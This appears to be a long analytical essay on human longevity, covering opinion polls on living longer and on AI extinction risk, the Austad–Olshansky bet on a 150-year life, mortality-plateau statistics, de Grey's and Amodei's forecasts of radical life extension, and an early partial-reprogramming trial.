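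The question about 2050 is badly worded. Anyone aged 120 in 2050 would have been 82 or 83 at the time of the survey, so the average American could not reach that age by then. Those who said yes presumably meant that by 2050 people could expect to live that long. A 75-year-old respondent could also say yes without expecting to benefit.

The same poll found that 69% expected a cure for most cancers by 2050. A person can expect this and still doubt that people will live to 120, because a cure for cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy. More than half of the respondents had never heard of radical life extension before the interview, which means many of their answers were first reactions.

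The difference between what people want and what they believe is possible is clearest in Britain. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, 10% of Britons thought that humans would one day be able to live forever, and 73% thought it would never be possible. Yet 41% said they would like to live forever if they could stop ageing at the age of their choice and keep their mental capacities. At least 31% therefore wanted to live forever on those terms without believing that it would ever be possible.

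The share of people who say they want to live forever varies with the question. In a 2018 YouGov poll, 17% of Britons wanted to, even with good health guaranteed, and 40% did not want to reach 100. In Theos/Faraday's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), 19% of 5,153 people said they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it. YouGov's *Life Expectancy* (2022) asked Americans without setting any conditions and found that 27% wanted to live forever and 51% did not.

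Most people want to live somewhat longer than average. In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked 8,750 American adults what age they would like to reach, and the average answer was 91 (*On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91*, 2025). In 2013, the median answer was 90. Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed 5,000 people in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan. In every country except Japan, people wanted to live longer than the national life expectancy, but only a minority would make sacrifices to do so.

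Americans view actual treatments more favourably than immortality. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 adults for National Geographic. In the poll, 42% said they would take a daily pill that restored cells to a younger state if regulators approved it. But 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it meant no physical or mental decline, and only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should try to treat.

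Pollsters rarely ask whether people expect longer lives for themselves. One survey came close by asking whether human lifespan would increase within the respondent's lifetime. *Will the human life span increase within your lifetime?* (Mikhail, 2025) reports that more men than women said it would, and that men were also more confident of reaching 100. Women are more likely to reach that age. The question does not show how many extra years people expect, since a "yes" could mean an increase of six months or a century.

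### Extinction in the polls

Polls about artificial intelligence usually ask about the risk to humanity, not about any effect on ageing. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues.

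These voters may believe what they say, because the reported question gives no date. A voter could think extinction likely in 500 years and still expect to live to 85. The date makes a large difference to life expectancy. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to live to 80, and then comes to believe there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone when she is 60. Her life expectancy should fall to 70.

Other polls measure worry, which is even less like a forecast. A person may be very concerned about a 2% chance of extinction, or unconcerned about a larger chance because they can do nothing about it. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov later found that concern had risen during 2025.

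People's answers about AI don't form a consistent view of the future either. Android Central reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and most thought AI would one day destroy humanity. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of respondents gave both answers. They may have been thinking of a weapon or an accident that doesn't require superior intelligence, or they may have answered each question without considering the other.

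### The missing question

None of these surveys has respondents estimate their own life expectancy both with and without transformative technology, meaning technology that changes living conditions at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No other survey that is easy to find does either. Without such a question, researchers cannot tell whether someone who expects to die at 80 has considered radical change and dismissed it, or has never thought about it.

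A good survey would start, before any mention of technology, with the Health and Retirement Study question about the chance, from 0 to 100, that the respondent will live to a given age. It would then describe two futures, one in which AI can do nearly all human intellectual work within 20 years and one in which AI remains an ordinary tool. Respondents would estimate their chance of living to that age in each future, and the chance that the first future will happen.

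The answers would be easy to check for consistency. Suppose a man of 40 gives himself a 60% chance of reaching 85 if AI remains an ordinary tool and an 80% chance if it does not, and thinks the two futures equally likely. His overall chance should be 70%, so if he had first estimated it at 60%, he had left out the possible effect of the technology.

The survey would need to cover several ages. Suppose a woman of 40 thinks advanced AI might cure ageing or kill everyone, and answers as follows.

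| Chance of living to | AI remains an ordinary tool | AI does nearly all intellectual work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 75% |
| 85 | 60% | 60% |
| 120 | 0% | 30% |

If the interviewer asked only about 85, she would seem to think that AI makes no difference to how long she will live.

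## The wager on a 150-year life

In 2000 two specialists in ageing bet money on whether anyone already born would reach 150. The biologist Steven Austad bet that someone would, and S. Jay Olshansky, the demographer who had forecast slower gains in life expectancy, bet that nobody would. The bet is about maximum lifespan, so one person reaching 150 would settle it even if average life expectancy never changed.

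### The terms of the bet

At a small conference in Los Angeles in 1999, a reporter asked when the first person would live to be 150. In Aventine's *The Billion-Dollar Bet*, a podcast episode from about 2025, Austad recalls that nobody wanted to risk an answer until he blurted out that he thought that person was already alive. His friend Olshansky called to say Austad couldn't be serious, and they agreed to bet on it.

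They signed a contract on 15 September 2000, according to The Herald, and each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad wins if, by 2150, at least one person born in or before 2000 has reached 150 with "cognition intact", as Mccann puts it in *Wanna Bet?*. According to Mainebiz's *Living to 150?*, the money will go to one of the winner's descendants or to a designated university. In 2016 the two men doubled the total stake to $600. The Oklahoma research institute OMRF links the increase to a paper in *Nature* which implied that human lifespan had reached its limit.

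Published estimates of the payout range from $200 million to $1 billion. The higher figure requires returns of about 10% a year for 150 years. At 7%, the fund would grow to only about $10 million, before adjusting for inflation.

Austad's side cannot win before 2059, when the oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, would turn 150. She is 117, according to *The world's oldest living person just turned a year older. Meet Ethel* (Martin, 2026).

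### Why each man expects to win

Austad's original reason was that laboratory animals on restricted diets lived 20% or 30% longer. The longest recorded human life was 122 years, and 20% more would be nearly 150. He now also cites about a dozen drugs that lengthen animals' lives. Aventine describes an experiment in which mice received the drug rapamycin from the age of nine months, roughly equivalent to a person's thirties. The males lived about 23% longer and the females about 26%. A 23% increase would raise the human record to 150, though a drug that raises the average lifespan of a group need not raise its maximum by the same proportion.

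Olshansky argues that close to half of people past the age of 100 die each year, so it would take billions of centenarians to produce one who outlived Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days. That is far too pessimistic, because even if half died every year from 100 onwards, about one centenarian in six million would outlive her. But his argument works very well against a life of 150 years, which would take about a million billion centenarians at the same death rate.

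Olshansky and Austad describe different ways to reach 150. Olshansky calculates the chance that someone gets there by luck, with human biology as it is now. Austad expects a new medicine to lower the risk of dying.

### Reaching 150 by luck

If the annual risk of death stays at 50% after age 110, the chance of surviving from 110 to 150 is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. On average, one person would reach 150 for every trillion who reached 110, and a trillion is more than a hundred times the world's present population.

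The exact yearly risk of death after 110 changes the odds of reaching 150, but not enough to make the bet likely to win. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, put that risk at about 47%, which would give a 110-year-old about a one in 100 billion chance of reaching 150. With more recent data, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, estimated the risk at 52%, which lowers the chance to about one in six trillion.

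If the chance of dying each year stays at 50% after 110, the age of the longest-lived person rises by about one year each time the number of people who reach 110 doubles. Of 1,000 people who reach 110, one would probably live to about 120. The main international database holds 1,119 verified deaths at 110 or over, the oldest of them Calment's. The record should therefore keep rising as more people reach 110, but very slowly.

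### The claim of a limit near 115

*Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016), by Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg, was probably the paper that preceded the doubling of the stake. They took the highest reported age at death each year in the United States, Britain, Japan and France. According to the World Economic Forum's *The science behind immortality* (2017), that age rose between 1968 and 1994, then levelled off or fell slightly between 1995 and 2006. Life expectancy kept rising throughout. Dong and colleagues concluded that people would be unlikely to live past about 115, with Calment as an exception.

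Kwon (2017) reports in *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* that five groups published rebuttals in June 2017. Belzile and colleagues also judge the method flawed. A trend line through yearly records reveals very little about a limit unless the researcher accounts for how many people were old enough to set a record and which deaths the database includes. Records also come at irregular intervals even when underlying conditions stay the same, so twelve years without an upward trend are weak evidence of a ceiling.

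Dong and colleagues put the chance of someone reaching 125 in any given year at less than one in 10,000. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to a news headline that used this figure to suggest that nobody would beat Calment's record of 122. In *No no no no no on 'The oldest human lived to 122'* (Gelman, 2017), he called much of the argument ridiculous. People have since lived well past the proposed limit of 115. Kane Tanaka of Japan was 118 in 2021, and Caterham has now passed the limit by two years.

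### The mortality plateau

The rule that the record rises by a year with each doubling depends on the hazard staying flat after 110. Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues published the best-known evidence for such a plateau in 2018. They used Italian records of 3,373 women and 463 men who were at least 105 at some point between 2009 and 2015. Of these people, 953 were still alive at the end of that period. They found that the hazard stopped rising after 105.

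The biologist Saul Newman replied that a few random errors in recorded ages could produce the same pattern. A man recorded as 110 who is really 100 is less likely to die that year than a true 110-year-old. Each year, people like him make up more of the survivors and lower the measured hazard. Kenneth Wachter, one of Barbi's co-authors, accepts that this can happen in principle, but in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (Wachter, 2018) he argues that Newman's model requires implausibly many errors at extreme ages. The researchers had birth certificates for people over 110, and the way Italy registered births ruled out the clerical mistakes Newman had in mind.

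Wachter's answer is strong for Italy, where the researchers checked the records individually, but it doesn't settle the matter for other countries. In Gavrilov and Gavrilova's American data, the hazard kept rising instead of levelling off once they removed doubtful cases. Small numbers are a further problem, as *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* notes. But *Human mortality at extreme age*, by four of the statisticians who wrote the 2021 review, found that a constant hazard after 108 fitted Italian, French and international data well.

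Neither a plateau nor a steadily rising hazard implies a fixed maximum age. With a rising hazard, the chance of surviving another year shrinks but never reaches zero. Belzile and colleagues found no sign of a limit in most of their estimates, and they think any limit lies well above Calment's age. However, with earlier data their tests had only a little over a 50% chance of detecting a limit just below 140. Their data cover ages 105 to 122, so any statement about 150 is an extrapolation far beyond the ages people have reached.

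A 150-year life is more likely if the mortality hazard levels off after age 110. If the hazard instead kept doubling every eight years, the chance of surviving from 110 to 150 would be less than one in 10^100.

### Records that may fall by 2100

Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, combined the plateau with a forecast of how many people will reach 110 this century in thirteen countries, including the United States, Japan and France. If N people reach 110 and each has a chance s of surviving any further year, the chance that at least one of them lives another k years is

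1 − (1 − s^k)^N

Both s and N are uncertain, so Pearce and Raftery drew 100,000 pairs of plausible values and simulated the longest life for each pair. The table shows some of the results.

| Age | Probability that someone reaches it by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3.3% |
| 134 | 0.8% |
| 136 | 0.2% |
| 140 | 0.01% |

Pearce and Raftery conclude that Calment's record is almost certain to fall and that a life of 135 years is extremely unlikely. Dong and colleagues' estimate implies that, over eighty years, there is a less than 1% chance that anyone will reach 125, so the two papers disagree sharply. Pearce and Raftery's method is better because it accounts for the growing number of very old people. Their near-certainty that the record will fall still depends on the risk of death levelling off at very old ages, and every figure in the table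 would be lower if that risk kept rising.

Zak's *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* disputes Calment's record lifespan, which is more than three years longer than the next longest. Pearce and Raftery find the evidence against her record weak, and their results barely change when they exclude her.

The table stops well short of 150. If each additional year of age roughly halves the probability, the chance that somebody reaches 150 by luck is around one in ten million. More people will reach 110 between 2100 and the end of the bet, but even ten times as many would raise that chance only to about one in a million. Olshansky seems to have judged this well from the start, since Mccann quotes him as saying that 130 was possible and 150 was not.

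### Reaching 150 through medicine

If a new medicine cut the yearly risk of death after 110 from 50% to 25%, the chance of living from 110 to 150 would be 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000. That is eleven million times the chance without the medicine. Pearce and Raftery's probabilities imply that roughly 300,000 people will reach 110 this century. If all of them took the medicine for the rest of their lives, about three would reach 150.

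Let p be the probability that a sufficiently powerful medicine arrives in time, and q the probability that someone then reaches 150. Austad's chance of winning is roughly

p × q + one in ten million

Demographers can estimate the last term but can say little about p, because their data record the deaths of people who had no such medicine. Any probability of a 150-year life above a tiny fraction of a percent is therefore a forecast about technology. That includes the 30% on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*, and would also include an estimate of 1%.

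Belzile and colleagues found no clear difference in survival after 110 between countries, between men and women, or between people who died in earlier and later years. Whatever has helped 80-year-olds live longer has had no clear effect on people of 110. This evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect the kind of medical progress seen so far to halve the hazard at that age. A treatment that halved it would have to work differently.

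Olshansky and Austad both expect scientists to slow ageing. In James Mitchell Crow's 2026 *Nature* feature, excerpted in Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?*, Olshansky says that survival cannot go much beyond today's level "as long as ageing remains unmodified". But he is "very optimistic" that scientists will slow ageing, and he thinks they will do it in his and Austad's lifetime. Austad says scientists are "very close".

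So they disagree mainly about how large the effect will be and who will benefit from it. If a treatment arrived around 2050, the youngest people who could win the bet for Austad would be 50. For one of them to reach 150 instead of Calment's 122, the treatment would have to extend their remaining life from 72 years to 100, an increase of 39%. The growing number of very old people makes this easier, because it raises the chance that someone would outlive Calment even without treatment. A person who would have reached 128 needs an increase of only 28%.

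Olshansky also objects that the treatment must reach the right person, who may already have died in a car accident. This objection is serious if few people take the drug. If the annual risk of death after 110 is 50%, and only one in a thousand of the people who would reach that age took the drug, the longest-lived among them would probably have reached only about 118 without it, ten years less than the longest-lived person in the whole group. To get that person to 150, the drug would have to stretch the years after 50 by 47%. A treatment that only a few rich people took would therefore improve Austad's chances much less than one that everybody took.

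A theoretical study in *npj Aging* suggests how much of ageing a medicine might have to remove before 150-year lives became ordinary. Brown (2026) reports in *What Stops Us From Living to 200* that the researchers imagined curing most forms of ageing except somatic mutations, the errors that build up in the DNA of body cells. People in the model could live 146 to 194 years. That range is a ceiling under those assumptions, and Brown compares it with today's life expectancy, not with the longest recorded lifespan. The bet requires only one exceptional person to reach 150, so a much weaker medicine might be enough.

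Austad and Olshansky also want different evidence that a drug lengthens life. Austad told Aventine that he would infer this if the drug changed the rate of ageing at the molecular level over five years. He jokes that Olshansky would wait until everyone taking it was dead. Austad's method could give an answer before 2150, but only if the molecular measurements predict deaths at ages no patient has yet reached. Olshansky told the podcast's host that he didn't know how much longer people would live with a treatment that slowed ageing.

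## Predictions that medicine will outrun ageing

The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who defined escape velocity by how fast death rates fall, expects far longer lives than the 150 years Austad bet on. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007), he wrote that many people then alive would live to 1,000. He thought complete control over ageing would take centuries, but argued that people could reach 1,000 without it because a partial treatment gives scientists time to develop a better one.

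De Grey first set out the argument in full in 2004. A treatment that added 30% to healthy life would give the first people to receive it about 20 more years. If scientists used those years to find a second treatment that added another 30%, the same people would live to take it, and so on. The geneticist David Sinclair and other prominent gerontologists said at the time that 30% was about the most medicine could achieve. De Grey thought 30% would be enough if progress continued.

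### Repeated partial repair

De Grey treats ageing as a build-up of molecular and cellular damage that the body's normal chemistry causes and that does little harm until there is a lot of it. He sorts the damage into seven categories and wants to repair each kind instead of slowing its build-up. Early therapies would repair only some of the damage. For example, a drug might break some of the chemical links that stiffen arteries and leave others intact.

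In de Grey's example, a therapy makes 60-year-olds biologically 40. By 80 they are biologically 60 again, but they have 80 years' worth of the damage that the therapy misses and only 20 years' worth of the damage it can repair, so repeating it helps them much less. His numbers are consistent if the therapy misses two thirds of all damage. In that case, a second treatment takes about seven years off a patient's biological age and a third takes off about two. By 90 the therapy can no longer make anyone biologically younger than 60.

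The outcome is different if the therapy keeps improving. In the table, patients return for treatment each time their biological age reaches 60. The improving therapy starts the same as the fixed one, but the share of damage it misses halves every 40 years.

| Treatment | Fixed therapy: age, and biological age afterwards | Improving therapy: age, and biological age afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60, then 40 | 60, then 40 |
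| Second | 80, then 53 | 80, then 38 |
| Third | 87, then 58 | 102, then 33 |
| Fourth | 89, then 59 | 130, then 26 |

In this simple model, a patient's biological age just after treatment is u × A, where A is their age in years and u is the share of damage that the therapy misses. It stays constant if u falls at the same percentage rate as A rises. At 60, one more year adds a sixtieth to A, so u must fall by about 1.7% a year, a rate that would halve it in 42 years. The required halving time rises to 55 years at age 80 and 83 years at age 120. De Grey reports almost the same result from his work with the programmer Chris Phoenix, in which u had to halve roughly every 40 years at first and more slowly after that.

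Phoenix and de Grey (2007), in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, simulated how damage builds up and kills people, then added therapies to repair it. They concluded that a plausible rate of progress could extend life indefinitely once the therapies passed a threshold of effectiveness. There is a threshold because a therapy that adds only two years of life gives scientists only two years to improve it. The model's match with observed death rates supports its account of how damage kills, but is much weaker evidence about repair, because the people whose deaths it matched had not received these therapies.

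The same reasoning led de Grey to expect that humans could escape ageing and mice could not. A two-year-old mouse with one year left might get three from a good therapy, but researchers would then have only two years to find a better one. For a 60-year-old, they would have 20 years. He therefore thinks it will be harder to double a middle-aged person's remaining life than a mouse's, but much easier to multiply it by ten or thirty.

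### Why ten years of age could matter so much

De Grey also calculated that if death rates at all ages fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The gap is so small because someone already frail when the therapies arrive would spend many years at high risk of dying, while a slightly younger person would never become that frail.

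Suppose medicine starts to improve so quickly that each person's hazard falls by 5% a year despite ageing. If the hazard is h at the start, the hazards of all future years add up to h/0.05, and the chance of surviving all those years is about e^(−h/0.05). The table applies this to American men. The hazards at 80 and 90 come from the 2023 life table, and the eight-year doubling rule gives the other two.

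| Age when rapid progress starts | Hazard that year | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 70 | 2.4% | 62% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 33% |
| 90 | 16% | 4% |

A man of 70 would have nearly twice the chance of a man of 80. If progress started ten years later, today's 70-year-old would be 80 when it began, so for anyone past middle age the date of a breakthrough matters about as much as whether it comes.

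These figures rest on an extreme assumption. For a person's risk of dying to fall by 5% a year as they age, death rates at each age would have to fall by about 13% a year, and after fifty years they would be a thousandth of today's. Rejuvenation might conceivably reduce deaths from old age that much, but de Grey accepts that accidents would still kill people, so nobody would survive indefinitely.

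### A newer model of damage

Biologists and physicists have since proposed other equations for damage. The best developed is the saturating-removal model of Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute:

dx/dt = ηt − βx/(κ + x) + noise

Here x is the amount of damage and t is age, and a person dies when x crosses a threshold. The rate at which damage is produced, ηt, rises with age because the units that produce it accumulate. Removal speeds up as damage increases, but its rate can never exceed β. According to *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a report on a scientific meeting, the model reproduces the exponential rise in death rates, their slower rise at the oldest ages and the steady decline in bodily functions.

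The production of damage overtakes the maximum rate of removal, β, at age β/η. If that age is 100, a drug that raised β by 10% would delay the crossover to 110. A single improvement therefore postpones the problem, as in de Grey's example. To postpone it forever, medicine would have to keep raising β in step with age. The alternative is to remove the units that produce the damage.

Fight Aging!'s *The Saturating-Removal Model of Damage Accumulation and Effects of Lifestyle on Aging* reproduces a finding that, in the model, differences of more than a few percent in how fast people produce or remove damage lead to unrealistically long lives. A drug with a modest effect on either rate might then take people past any age on record. But the finding also implies that no common gene or habit changes these rates by much, since nobody lives that long. In *Extending maximal human lifespan*, Alon suggests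 that humans, the longest-lived primates, may be close to their natural limit.

### Predictions that have come due

None of these models can predict how fast therapies will improve. De Grey's evidence for that is the history of aviation. Inventors failed for centuries to build a flying machine, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, progress was smooth. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first commercial jet followed after another 22 years, and Concorde 20 years after that. The comparison suits his purpose poorly because it stops at Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003. Passenger aircraft have been slower since then, whereas his argument requires therapies to keep improving.

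De Grey's own forecasts concern a milestone he calls robust mouse rejuvenation. To reach it, researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two thirds of their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. In 2004 he saw a high probability of this within ten years, given about $100 million a year in funding. He thought therapies for humans would probably take at least 25 years and might take 100. In 2007 he expected the mouse therapies "in a decade or so" and human ones a decade or two later.

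| Forecast | Date implied | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| De Grey (2004): mouse milestone, if funded | 2014 | Missed |
| De Grey (2007): mouse therapies | about 2017 | Missed |
| De Grey (2007): human therapies | about 2027 to 2037 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil (2018): escape velocity | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |

In a 2025 talk, *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, de Grey described an experiment in which a combination of treatments added about four months to the lives of mice, roughly as much as restricting the diet of old mice does. Trebling the last year of life for mice that normally live three years would add 24 months. He now plans to test eight treatments on 2,000 mice.

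De Grey made his 2004 forecast conditional on funding, so its failure counts fully against him only if the funding came. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman have funded anti-ageing research, though not necessarily the repairs de Grey wanted. His 2007 forecast did not state a funding condition. The two missed dates for mice also make his dates for humans less likely, because he expected human therapies to come at least ten years after the mouse ones.

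The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said in 2018 that escape velocity was 10 to 12 years away, according to the encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity*. He also expects it to arrive before people notice, which could make his forecast hard to check. Death rates are a reasonable test, because escape velocity would require them to fall by about 10% a year.

Current gains in life expectancy are not close to escape velocity, which requires twelve months a year. In *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, the physician John Griffin (2026) quotes Sinclair's estimate that science now adds about three months a year. Even that is generous, because under the eight-year doubling rule a three-month gain requires death rates to fall by about 2% a year, and the ONS assumes a fall of 1.1%. For Kurzweil to be right, the pace would have to increase at least fivefold by 2030.

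Many people who study ageing expect far smaller gains. The German article *Ethics of a long life* calls talk of 1,000-year lives a distraction from practical problems and says such radical changes are not achievable in the short or medium term. For *Will you live to 150?*, Mikhail (2024) asked several longevity researchers and doctors how long people might live. One expected people under 50 to live to about 100, and the most hopeful said 120 or more. The geneticist Nir Barzilai put today's maximum at around 115 and said that funding affects how quickly medicine can target ageing.

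### A century of biology in ten years

Optimists now often look to artificial intelligence for the faster progress that de Grey's argument depends on. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct laboratory experiments. He thought it could exist as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and his forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

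Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few people tend to make them and the discoveries often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could work on many discoveries at once.

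He guesses from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that AI could make a century's progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments cannot start until others have produced results.

The CRISPR example supports his case, but he chose it because the discovery came late. Other discoveries may have come almost as soon as the necessary instruments and data existed, and more intelligence would not have made those happen much sooner. His list doesn't show how common each kind of discovery is. A tenfold increase is plausible if talent is the main constraint, but much too high if the main constraint is data.

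Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century. He adds that some drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. He says people with a lifespan of 150 might reach escape velocity, though there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

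This is the weakest step in the argument. As Amodei acknowledges, the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that cannot be repeated. If adult death rates fall by 1% a year for a century, the eight-year doubling rule gives a gain of about 12 years. At 2.1% a year, the pace needed to keep up with the record line of Oeppen and Vaupel, the gain is about 25 years. A gain of 75 years would require death rates below a six-hundredth of their present level. If AI research delivered a normal century of progress in ten years, life expectancy would, by these estimates, reach between 90 and 105.

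Amodei answers that smooth trends usually combine many different causes, so scientists would probably find some way to continue this one. That could be true if they learned to slow ageing during the century, but then the forecast depends on that discovery and not on the trend.

He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2025, saying that if doubling the human lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, AI might achieve it in five to ten (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). Many gerontologists would dispute the premise that lifespan would double in 100 years without AI.

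Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within the next decade or so. Olshansky estimates that curing all the major fatal diseases would bring life expectancy to about 90, so ending disease would lead to lifespans of 150 only if ageing itself counted as a disease.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz adds AI to de Grey's argument. In FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, he describes AI and rapidly improving treatments keeping people healthy until the next generation of therapies is ready. On this view, existing drugs that reduce heart disease risk matter mainly because they help people survive until then.

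### How long it takes to test a drug against ageing

AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to test whether people who took it lived longer. Suppose 10,000 people aged 60, each with a 1% annual risk of death, take a drug that halves the rate at which that risk rises with age, and another 10,000 take a placebo. After five years, about 610 people in the placebo group and 540 in the drug group will have died. This difference is barely large enough to rule out chance, even though the drug would eventually add decades to life.

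Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. When a treatment has a large effect, a small trial can detect it and regulators move faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in two.

His reply works for only some treatments. The vaccine trials were fast because volunteers caught COVID within months. A therapy that made 60-year-olds biologically 40 would cut their death rate by more than 80% at once. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 60 would die within five years without the therapy and about 11 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A trial could therefore show quickly whether de Grey's repairs work, but not whether a drug that only slows ageing does, and most of the drugs that lengthen animals' lives seem to be of that kind.

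Even a successful trial of a repair therapy would provide little evidence about whether people could live to 150, because it would show only that the therapy worked on the damage that kills people at 65. De Grey himself expects new kinds of damage to appear at ages nobody has yet reached, and researchers cannot find them in a trial until somebody is that old.

A biomarker, a measurement in blood or tissue that shows how fast a person is ageing, would shorten the wait to learn whether a treatment extends life. Amodei thinks a reliable one may be the most important missing piece. It would have to stay reliable even when developers designed drugs to improve it. A drug might lower a patient's score by changing the molecules that the test measures while leaving the underlying damage alone. To find out whether that has happened, researchers must wait to see when people die. Amodei concedes that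 scientists might double the human lifespan within his forecast period of five to ten years without yet knowing that they had.

Experiments on animals are faster but often a poor guide to people. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, and nobody has come close to that in people. Like Amodei, de Grey is a well-known optimist about ageing, but he argued in 2004 that restricting food would add a similar number of years in any species, rather than a similar percentage. If the drugs that Amodei mentions work in the same way as a restricted diet, the 50% they add to a rat's three years would mean only about 18 months for a person.

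Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal models, or simulations good enough to replace some trials. In *Molecular Systems Biology at 20*, Alon suggests more specifically that equations like his could help researchers translate results from animals to people. A treatment that slows the production of damage stretches the whole survival curve, while one that improves the removal of damage makes the curve steeper. Researchers could use the curve's shape to work out what a drug does in mice before giving it to people, though they would still have to check that it does the same in people.

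Treatments are also difficult to deliver to the body's cells. In 2007 no method of gene therapy could safely reach every cell, and de Grey expected early therapies to protect only some of them. Regulation adds a further delay. Griffin notes that the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not recognise ageing as a disease, so companies must test their treatments on particular illnesses. Amodei agrees that regulation slows drug development, but he points out that successful medicines, unlike supersonic aircraft, usually do become widely available.

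### Partial reprogramming in patients

The first human trial of a treatment meant to make cells younger began in 2026. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell can no longer do its job and may become cancerous. Partial reprogramming switches on some of the genes for a limited time, so that an old nerve cell becomes younger but remains a nerve cell. In 2020 Sinclair's laboratory used three of the four genes to regenerate damaged optic nerves in mice and restore lost vision.

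Life Biosciences (2026), a company that Sinclair co-founded, announced on 9 June that it had treated its first patient. Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into the eye. The genes switch on when the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline and switch off when the patient stops. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that the company aims to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with a sudden form of optic nerve damage. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* puts the expected total at 18.

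The eye is a cautious choice because a tumour or other side effect there is less likely to kill the patient. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity company, told Ledford that there was a high potential for catastrophic side effects. The company's chief scientist said it was not trying to rejuvenate the whole body, though it hoped to do so eventually.

In October, Life Biosciences published results for the first three glaucoma patients, who had received the lowest dose. After 56 days none had suffered a serious side effect, and the safety board approved a dose three times as high. Two of the three did better on a test of detecting lights across their field of vision. In both of these patients, at least 28% of the points tested had improved by more than 4 decibels.

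These results are encouraging about safety but provide very little evidence of benefit. There were only three patients, they knew they had received the treatment, and the test depends on their responses. The company has not yet published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Even a clear success would show only that the genes can repair one kind of nerve cell, leaving open whether the treatment could benefit other organs or help anyone live longer.

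A success would also favour Sinclair's theory of ageing over de Grey's. Sinclair holds that ageing is largely a loss of epigenetic information, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. If he is right, one treatment might reverse many of the changes that de Grey wants to repair separately. The treatment would not correct mutations in the DNA itself, which are the remaining limit in the *npj Aging* study.

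To reverse ageing in general, a treatment would have to reach the whole body. Sinclair's laboratory is developing SL-100, a mixture of small molecules that people could swallow. Griffin reports the laboratory's claim that SL-100 raised the average lifespan of mice bred to age very fast by 25% and their maximum lifespan by 33%. The median rose by only 15.4%, which was not statistically significant in this small, unfinished study. The laboratory has not published the results or disclosed the ingredients, and these mice may respond differently from ordinary ones. When another Harvard group tried to rejuvenate whole mice with a chemical mixture, low doses had no effect and higher doses were toxic.

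## Forecasting platforms on ageing and very long lives

Forecasting platforms combine probabilities from many people and keep a record that others can check later, whereas de Grey and Kurzweil each arrived at their dates alone. Metaculus, the website where forecasters put the chance of a 150-year life at 30%, has run more than a dozen questions about ageing and long lives. Anyone can register and answer them.

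The figure Metaculus publishes is usually a median weighted towards recent forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is a probability. For a question about a date, it is the day by which forecasters see an even chance that the event will have happened.

### A tournament about the next hundred years

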